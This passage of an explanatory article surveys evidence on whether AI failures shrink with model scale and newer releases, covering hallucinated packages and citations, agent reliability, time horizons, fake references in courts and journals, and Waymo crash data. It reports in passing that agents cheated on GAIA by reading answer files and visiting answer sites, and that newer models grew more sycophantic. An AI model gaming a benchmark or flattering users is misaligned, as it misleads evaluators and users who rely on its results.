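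DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, invented details for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For one called dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to treat as real, and programmers who follow the model's instructions will install it.

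MiniMax-M3, a 428B model, did best on these packages but was still fooled half the time. It reasons at length before answering, and on 28 of the study's 361 requests, including some that were solvable, it reached its text limit without giving an answer. It did better than a larger model, which suggests that something other than size explains its result.

The table probably overstates the effect of size alone. All the models in the smallest group came out in 2023 or 2024, and all those in the largest group came out in 2025 or 2026, so the table partly compares older models with newer ones. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32B parameters at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt those models' performance.

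Comparisons within a model family give mixed results. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, at 20B and 120B, each invented something in response to 46% of the trick requests. Dasu and colleagues consider this their cleanest comparison. But these models use only part of their network for each word, about 3.6B parameters in the smaller and 5.1B in the larger, so they differ less in scale than their names suggest. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rate fell from 69% at 7B to 37% at 32B.

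An automatic lookup would address the most dangerous of these failures at any model size, as it would for invented citations. It would miss the 43% of hallucinations that were working code with a false claim about what the code did.

### Do larger models become less reliable?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a July preprint also by a single author, makes a much stronger claim against scale. It begins with the sentence "Bigger language models are less reliable." Chakrabarti asked models for long, detailed factual answers and had another model, Claude, check each claim by searching the web. He then estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase in that share by the end.

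On a set of questions called LongFact++, the relative rise was 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 152.8% for the largest. That sounds like a steep loss of reliability, but the larger model started from a much lower error rate. The error rate at the end is:

end rate = start rate × (1 + relative rise)

For the 0.6B model, this is 63.0% × 1.139, or about 72%. For the 32B model, it is 11.1% × 2.528, or about 28%. The same calculation for each size gives:

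| Qwen3 model | Error rate at start | Relative rise | Error rate at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model's answers decay more than the smallest's, but they contain fewer errors even at the end. The relative rise grows so quickly mainly because the starting rate shrinks. In percentage points, the 4B model has the largest rise. (The end rates are approximate, because Chakrabarti estimated the starting rate and the relative rise with different statistical methods.)

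His evidence that errors lead to more errors has a similar explanation. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 0.6B model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8B model, the ratio was 1.71. The ratio rose because the chance of an unsupported claim fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim, but only from 80% to 50% after an unsupported one.

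Results on his other two tests were less favourable to the larger models. On short biographies, the same calculation gives an end rate of about 36% for the 14B model and 45% for the 32B model, though the margins of error are wide. On subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, the end rate was about 92% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest, so model size made very little difference by the end of an answer.

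The title is therefore misleading if "reliability" means how often a model is right, but the decay still matters because someone who checks the first few claims in an answer and finds them correct may trust the rest. The 32B model makes fewer mistakes than the 0.6B model, but the start of its answers is a poorer guide to what follows. On LongFact++, its error rate at the end of an answer is 2.5 times the rate at the start, compared with 1.1 times for the 0.6B model.

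Chakrabarti also found that false claims become harder to detect once a model has made one. A common detection method, like the two-answer check, looks for differences in meaning between a model's repeated answers. In the models up to 8B, this signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another than for the first.

The models he tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and he ran them without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use. He also didn't have people check a sample of Claude's verdicts.

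### Inputs designed to mislead

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the photograph's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers include altered images in the training data. Ren and colleagues tested 63 classifiers trained this way. Those that were better at recognising ordinary images tended to be somewhat worse at recognising altered ones (a correlation of −41.8%). Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs, by contrast, correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on ordinary images.

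In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and his co-authors studied how adversarial training improves with scale. They found that larger models, more data and more computing power made classifiers harder to fool, but the gains came slowly and their scaling laws levelled off short of perfect performance. Part of the remaining error came from the test, because some attacks had changed an image so much that people no longer recognised the original object. A classifier that disagreed with the official label on such an image wasn't necessarily wrong.

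Canale found a somewhat more encouraging trend when he reanalysed published data on text classifiers, such as spam filters, in eight sizes from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computing power needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew only as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. As a share of the computing power used for the model's original training, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

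That result depended on training against the same kind of attack that the test used. Classifiers trained against a weaker attack missed the target at every size. Attackers can also use more computing power, and in these experiments extra computing power improved attacks faster than it improved adversarial training. A failure rate measured against today's attacks could therefore fall and then rise again without any change to the model.

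### Small models and fixed methods

The models in these experiments are mostly small and open, because researchers need to know a model's size and often need access to its internal calculations. Companies don't usually disclose the sizes of their leading commercial models. A trend measured up to 32 billion or 72 billion parameters may continue in much larger models, but the U-shaped results show that it may also reverse.

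A trend can change pace as models get larger. In Canale's study, the exponent for correcting false answers was −0.05 across all seven sizes but 0.63 when he used only models of 7B and above. A forecaster who fitted one line to the whole range would have underestimated how quickly correction became harder among the larger models. The study's Qwen2.5 models also differ in their proportions and some training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

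Researchers comparing model sizes also keep the training method as constant as they can, to isolate the effect of scale. Companies change the method between releases and often train against particular failures, so a failure that grows with scale may still become rarer in products, as Canale's sycophancy result suggests. Training can also make a failure worse. Ren and colleagues found that confidence was a worse guide to accuracy in models trained for chat than in models without that training. To find out how scale and training combine, researchers have to retest the products companies release.

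## Old failures retested on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. By their count, 22 of the 50 effects (44%) had largely disappeared, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. This is the most direct evidence so far on how often a published AI failure goes away. The two Stanford researchers put the paper online in November 2026 without peer review, so other specialists have had little chance to check it for mistakes.

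### When a finding counts as expired

One of the 50 findings comes from a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and searched for each work it cited. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on their study, Turner (2026) describes the rate of fake citations for leading models as at or approaching zero.

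To compare findings as different as fake citations and cultural bias, Queen and Zou converted each result into a relative effect size:

e = effect in newer models / effect in the original paper

If e is 1, the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and if e is 0, it has disappeared. Individual models vary, so the researchers fitted a trend line to each effect across the models' release dates and used the line's value on 30 September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if e was 0.2 or less.

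A fifth of the original effect can still be large. If the effect is the share of fake citations, a finding that started at 55% expires at 11%, or about one citation in nine. The leading models are well below that, but a law firm can't tell from the label "expired" alone whether a failure has become rare enough to stop checking for it.

The trend line summarises the whole panel, so a finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in some models and still affects the people who use them.

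In one case, earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but the fitted trend now indicates the opposite preference. AI reviewers may therefore still be biased, even though the original finding no longer holds.

### Which failures faded

| Outcome by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters; arithmetic in unusual number bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; abandoning a correct answer when challenged; leaking private details from meeting summaries |
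| Weakened | 17 | Failing questions that require two facts; mishandling instructions spread over several turns; inventing software packages; hallucinating about niche subjects; giving in to jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Persisted | 8 | Mostly preferences and matters of judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | AI judges favouring their own writing; praise that follows the user's preference; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

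Most of the failures that disappeared in newer models were on tasks with a clear right answer. A developer can generate thousands of letter-counting problems, mark them automatically and train a model on the results. Developers can't mark a model's praise for a user's poem the same way, because they have no set of correct answers for how much praise a poem deserves.

This may explain why different kinds of sycophancy changed in opposite directions. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held for newer models, including the finding that models drop a correct answer when the user objects, but models became more inclined to praise whatever the user prefers. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Extrapolating from that result would have predicted the increase in praise but missed the decline in giving in to objections.

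The weakened group includes several problems that Queen and Zou call structural limits. One is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that B is A. For example, it may know the name of an actor's mother but be unable to name her famous son. These problems have shrunk, which counts against the idea that a failure rooted in a model's design must be permanent, but none of them is on the expired list.

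Newer models stopped inventing citations but still invent software packages, though less often. Both failures involve a plausible name for something that doesn't exist, so the theory about patternless facts doesn't explain why the first declined faster. Developers may have worked harder on citations, or the package tests may be harder to pass.

Products can also avoid a failure that is getting worse in the model. For example, a model that has become worse at choosing random numbers evenly can run a short program to generate them instead.

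### How long the findings lasted

Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the 50 findings had either expired or weakened substantially. UA.News, relaying a report by *Nature*, gives an average of about 16 months from publication to disappearance, but this average covers only the 22 findings that expired.

The 16-month average leaves out the 28 findings that still held, so it should not be read as the life expectancy of an AI failure. If each of those 28 lasted four years in total, the average for all 50 would be about 34 months. If some of them always hold, there is no finite average.

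The lifespans also varied widely. Models stopped overcomplicating simple math problems about six weeks after researchers described the failure, but they kept describing Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years. Six weeks is hardly enough time for a company to read a paper, retrain a model and release it, so the overcomplicated solutions were probably already disappearing when researchers described them.

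These dates are estimates from trend lines. The oldest model in the panel came out in July 2024, so a finding published in early 2023 has no retests from its first year or more. If the effect vanished during that time, the panel can't show when.

A failure can shrink quickly and still take years to meet a strict limit. Suppose an effect shrinks at a steady exponential rate and reaches a fifth of its original size after 16 months. It halves about every seven months, so a failure rate of 55% would take a little over five years to fall to 0.1%. Fake citations have fallen faster than that in the leading models, but a forecaster who knows only that a finding expired can't assume other failures will do the same.

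The short lifespans also make it riskier to treat old measurements as current. Turner's example is an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One*, which found that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. Its authors tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and acknowledged this limitation.

### Applying the 44% to other failures

If the 50 findings were a random sample of AI failures, the margin of error on the 44% would be about 14 percentage points. But Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and fame may affect whether a failure gets fixed. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". They are more likely to respond to a failure that hundreds of researchers have cited than to one that a single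 hospital has noticed.

Selection can also make effects appear to shrink even when models have not improved. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and some striking results are large partly because of luck or a quirk of the one model tested. A retest on 20 other models would then tend to find a smaller effect. Reproduction checks, which Queen and Zou include, should help identify findings that never held up, but they are less useful for detecting those that were real but exaggerated.

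Some of the findings are also more like habits than failures. For example, whether a preference for longer answers is a fault depends on the reader. The 44% is therefore the share of published observations that stopped being true, and only roughly the share of failures that developers fixed.

Another difficulty is that the prompts were public. Queen and Zou had to reuse the original set-ups to compare their results with the original papers, but some had been public for almost four years. A company could have trained its models on them deliberately or included them unknowingly in data from the internet. A model that had merely learned how many Rs there are in "strawberry" would answer the old question correctly even if it couldn't count letters in other words. To check whether the models had improved more generally, researchers would have to write new prompts for each failure and see whether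 the failure rate had fallen as far on those.

An earlier retest that Zou co-authored shows another way a retest can mislead. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied that the researchers had found a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. If every number on a test is prime, for instance, a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" will drop from 100% to zero, even though it could never recognise a prime.

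An old test can make a failure look fixed when it isn't. A model that used to agree with everything a user said might pass an old sycophancy test by disagreeing with everything instead. A developer could also undo a real improvement in the next release, as happens with ordinary software.

The 44% is based on the weakest sense of "disappear", in which the original test no longer triggers the failure. It doesn't measure how often people run into the failure, which also depends on how many people use AI, for what, and with which models. For example, the newest models have almost stopped inventing citations, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented citations entered the scientific literature in 2025.

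### Agents that succeed more often

Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study that found only slight improvement in the reliability of AI agents over two years. In that study, Rabanser and colleagues used twelve metrics in four groups borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which scores each of the 15 agents from 0 to 1 in each group.

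| Group | What the researchers measured | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, separates successes from failures, and does well on the Brier score, which combines the two | 0.43 to 0.84 |
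| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26, each of which accounts for almost four percentage points of a score.

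Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. One possible reason for the difference is that the airline tasks are more structured, so there are fewer ways to go wrong.

Some of this stagnation follows from how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its five runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

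(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, as do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Scoring consistent failure highly is reasonable because an agent that always fails at a task is easy to plan around. But an agent that goes from five failures to three successes out of five drops from 1 to 0.04, although most customers would call that progress. The tracker's least accurate agent, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate, at 80%, has 0.85.

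As agents approach perfect accuracy, their consistency has to rise. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would have a consistency score of about 0.96. Low consistency may therefore partly be a stage that agents pass through as tasks go from impossible to easy, so the current plateau is weak evidence that low consistency will last.

(The study's preprint used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. After several readers spotted the mistake, the researchers corrected it, and their overall conclusion survived.)

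### Confidence and safety

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest. About three quarters of that difference comes from predictability, which the researchers summarise with the Brier score. Brier scores tend to improve with accuracy, so the modest rise in overall reliability may partly reflect the rise in accuracy, which the researchers wanted to keep separate.

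An agent's confidence can be right on average and still not help a supervisor decide what to check. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and says it is 80% sure every time. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but a supervisor can't tell from it which fifth of the work is wrong. The researchers measure how well confidence separates successes from failures by the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54, and the best score was 0.75.

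The newest models broke rules much less often on τ-bench, but the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken rules, and it could make mistakes.

The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could reach, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked these methods for the published version. Other teams that retest old failures face the same risk, because more capable agents are better at finding accessible answers.

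### Why findings can expire while reliability barely moves

The Princeton and Stanford results look more different than they are, partly because the researchers used different scales. The lowest-ranked agent in the Princeton tracker broke a rule on 33% of tasks and the highest-ranked on 2%. If the rate of a published failure fell that far, its relative effect size would be about 0.06, and Queen and Zou would class the failure as expired. On the Princeton scale, the same change is a rise from 0.67 to 0.98, and it doesn't count towards overall reliability.

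Robustness had little room to improve because most agents already handled broken tools and unfamiliar data formats well, with scores close to 1. But many models still made mistakes when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

The studies also looked at different kinds of failure. Queen and Zou's list consists of specific mistakes that researchers had publicised, whereas Rabanser and colleagues looked at general properties that most benchmarks don't measure, such as consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures. They think stated confidence improved and rule-breaking declined probably because developers worked on them deliberately. If so, both studies support the conclusion that failures tend to fade when developers can see them and try to fix them, while general progress did much less for the rest.

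A system can pass a retest on average and still be unreliable. Cicek and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a simple task about research hypotheses, asking each question ten times in identical words. The Brighter Side of News reports that the share of hypotheses ChatGPT got right all ten times rose from 66.3% in 2024 to 72.9% in 2025, so in 2025 it still gave at least one wrong answer for more than a quarter of them.

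If ChatGPT's errors had been independent, its 80% accuracy in 2025 would have produced ten right answers in a row only about 11% of the time. The actual figure was much higher, which means the errors clustered on particular hypotheses, so a two-answer check would miss many of them.

### Harder questions about the same failure

Queen and Zou list invented citations among the failures that have expired, but models often produced them on HalluHard, a benchmark that researchers in Switzerland and Germany released in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each opening question.

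The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Without web search the rate was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search came next at 38.2%. On the research questions, the researchers recorded separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim:

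| Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions | Without web search | With web search | Share of errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited source doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7% | 18% |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 35% |

The Decoder says that unsupported claims fell much less than invented sources. That is true relative to their starting rates, but unsupported claims fell by more percentage points, about 54 compared with 32. The remaining errors matter most to users. With web search, the great majority of Claude's sources were real, but they often didn't support its claims.

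GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had almost the same rate of nonexistent sources, 6.4%, but a 51.6% rate of unsupported claims. Someone who checked only whether the sources existed would have rated the two systems about equally.

HalluHard probably found many more invented sources than Queen and Zou's retest did because its questions are harder than a request for a short literature review, and because Claude Opus 4.5 is older than the best models in the Stanford panel. Researchers would have to give both tests to the same models to find out how much each difference matters. But Queen and Zou's results suggest that difficulty matters, since models still hallucinated about niche subjects, though less than before.

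The contrast is sharper on SimpleQA, an older test of short factual questions. GPT-5 Thinking with web search gets 95.1% of them right, and an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong, so factual errors on this test have nearly disappeared. HalluHard's questions were meant to be ones that models would still get wrong, so its 30% isn't the rate in ordinary use. Both companies have since released newer models, whose error rates may well be lower.

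The designers ran a further experiment with 350 short questions, which shows how easily a retest can flatter a model. When they asked about things that they had made up entirely, the models tended to decline to answer. When they asked about obscure but real things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries, the models hallucinated far more often. The researchers' explanation is that a model has seen scraps of information about the obscure subject, which is enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right. A tester who used only made-up names would conclude that the model knows when to abstain. (Models were much less careful about made-up software packages in Dasu and colleagues' tests, where the request took it for granted that the package existed.)

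A test made of single questions would also miss how hallucination rates changed during a conversation. They generally rose with each turn, because a model's earlier answers become part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. The exception was programming, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower than the opening request and the rate fell.

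### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2026, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

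Few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time, so METR also estimates 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 289 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27. (METR's estimates shift when it revises its tasks or methods. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 320 minutes for the same model at 50%, and a later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%.)

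The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to relate the two horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. For Opus 4.5, that gives 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

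Opus 4.5 fails at short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest. Under Ord's formula, an agent with a 289-minute half-life should complete about 94% of 27-minute tasks. Opus 4.5 completed about 80%, so it failed roughly three times as often as predicted.

One possible explanation is that mistakes are most likely near the start, for example because the agent misunderstands the instructions. Another is that some tasks are beyond the model however short they are. If 16% of tasks were impossible for Opus 4.5 and the rest followed Ord's formula with a half-life of 386 minutes, its horizons would be 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, exactly as METR estimated. Two figures can't settle which explanation is right, but the answer makes a big difference at higher success rates:

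| Assumption | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is the same in every minute | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The risk is highest at the start: success rate = 0.5^((t/289)^0.48) | 27 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 16% of tasks are impossible, and the risk is constant in the rest | 27 minutes | None | None |

These are illustrations, and the true curve probably mixes several effects. But they show that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of whether anyone could leave an agent unsupervised.

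The 80% horizon is growing quickly too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it doubles every 4.2 months. At that pace, a 27-minute horizon would exceed three hours within a year.

If Ord's formula held, the horizons at every success rate would grow at the same pace. A task that an agent completes 80% of the time today would reach 99% after about four and a half doublings, or 19 months. But if the agent fails because some tasks are beyond it at any length, a longer half-life on the other tasks won't fix those failures. An agent that can't do 16% of its tasks can complete at most 84% of them, so a forecaster would need to know how quickly that 16% is shrinking.

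## Failures in everyday use

A failure can become rarer in tests while people run into it more often. The number of failures depends on the failure rate and on exposure, which is how often people use a system in situations where the failure could occur:

failures = exposure × failure rate

If the failure rate falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, the number of failures doubles. Each answer is much less likely to be wrong, but a court or scientific journal that receives work from all users has to deal with twice as many failures.

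A test of the newest model can also understate the failure rate in everyday use, because older models stay in service. Suppose a new model invents 0.1% of its citations and an old one invents 20%. If a tenth of all AI-written citations still come from the old model, the overall rate is about 2.1%, or 21 times the new model's rate, and the old model produces 96% of the invented citations. An even better new model would hardly change the overall rate until more people stopped using the old one.

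People may also check AI output less as errors become rarer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that they might stop altogether once AI is right often enough. That could be a sensible decision. For example, if it costs a law firm $6 to check a citation and $3,000 when a fake one reaches the court, checking saves money as long as more than about 0.2% of citations are fake. With a model that invents 10% of its citations, the firm checks them all and catches 99% of the fakes, so 1 citation in 1,000 is a fake that reaches the court. With a model that invents only 0.15%, the firm stops checking, and the number of fakes reaching the court rises to 1.5 per 1,000 citations, even though this model invents citations about 67 times less often.

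The evidence that people behave this way is thin. Axios cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have a similar job. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony wears down these drivers' attention and that many of them trust the technology too much. Neither finding shows how much checking declines when the error rate falls.

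### Invented citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The software developer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread widely enough to "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

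His post was about *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database in which the French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects court decisions from around the world that deal with hallucinated material. The database had 212 cases on 16 July 2025, according to a mailing-list message by Jones (2025). Charlotin gave a total of 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports 2,184 on 10 October 2026. The total grew tenfold in 15 months, although the newest models in Queen and Zou's retest had almost stopped inventing citations.

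The list's proportional growth may be slowing, although Charlotin added about 4.1 cases a day between the first two dates and 5.0 a day between the last two. He also adds older decisions when he learns of them, so these figures don't show exactly when courts issued the decisions. Vaquill sorted the American cases involving lawyers by year and counted four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

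In 885 of the 1,492 American cases, the person who relied on the hallucinated material had no lawyer. Some of these cases probably arose because people who couldn't have written a legal brief before can now get a chatbot to produce one, complete with citations.

The database can't show whether AI-assisted filings have become more or less reliable. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Courts have also become more alert since the 2023 case, which gave judges and opposing lawyers more reason to look up unfamiliar decisions, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Better detection would have made the list grow even if people had filed the same number of fakes every year. The list also omits fakes that nobody noticed.

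It also gives little information about which models are responsible. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers. Such products often search a legal database before answering, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Some lawyers may therefore have submitted fakes after choosing a tool they expected to prevent them.

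### Invented references in medical papers

An audit of medical papers gives a clearer trend because the researchers applied one method to every year. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues scanned about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and looked for references to articles that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives these results:

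| Publication date | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold, so the increase isn't just a result of scientists publishing more. But it still depends on how many authors use AI. When a language model is the source, a fake reference reaches print only if the author uses the model for references, the model invents one, and nobody catches it:

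share of papers affected = share using AI × chance of a fake × chance that nobody catches it

If the chance of a fake had fallen tenfold over the same period, the other two factors together would have had to rise a hundredfold to produce the observed increase. That is possible, since few authors may have used AI for references in 2023, but it would be a very large change in about three years. A simpler explanation is that the models authors used had improved much less than the best ones. UA.News reports that Topaz attributes the rise to wider use of language models, including older ones.

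Peer review often adds months to the gap, so a paper that appeared in January 2026 may have been written with a model from early 2025. The audit also ended before some of the models in Queen and Zou's retest came out. It therefore doesn't contradict their finding, and someone would have to repeat the audit on later papers to see whether better models have reduced the number of fakes in print.

AI isn't the cause of every fabricated citation. The *Lancet* letter describing the audit, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers. The rise was sharpest in mid-2024, which Topaz's team notes coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but the timing alone can't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

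The audit probably missed many fakes. The researchers checked only references with an identification number from PubMed, a database of medical literature, which excluded 23% of references (HealthDay, 2026). An article that doesn't exist has no genuine PubMed number, so the excluded references may well have contained a higher share of fakes. The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references over about three years. Yin's estimate for 2025 alone was far higher, but it covered scientific papers in general rather than medical ones.

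Fake references also accumulate, so later researchers would still come across old ones even if every author switched to a perfect model tomorrow. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, and that "most people assume someone is checking". The Decoder reports that his team wants publishers to check references automatically before publication and to screen older papers too, which could reduce the number of fakes even if authors kept using poor models.

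### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, people often confidently predicted when driverless cars would arrive. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. The same year, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

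Tesla missed Musk's deadline, and Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Brin came closest, as Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eight years after his forecast. Fye and colleagues counted a five-year forecast as correct only if it came true within 18 months of the predicted date, so by their standard Brin's was too early. According to IIHS, no car can yet drive itself anywhere in all conditions. These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

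Anyone who concluded from the missed dates that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. That works out at about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common, but the reduction depended on the type of crash:

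| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the front-to-rear crashes may include some that its software could do little to prevent, such as another driver hitting a stationary robotaxi.

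These are the company's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. Researchers at IIHS examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

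Waymo's mileage has grown quickly too. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put it at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo later reported more than four million. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per mile was falling. The rate should matter to a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi, but a city planning for emergency calls also needs to know the total number of crashes.

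### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping for these buses and then driving past them while the signals were still on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to an update that changed how Waymo's software predicted what other road users were about to do. The software also had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and made it drive on. The feature had not caused this problem before, so a change intended to improve the system had produced a new failure.

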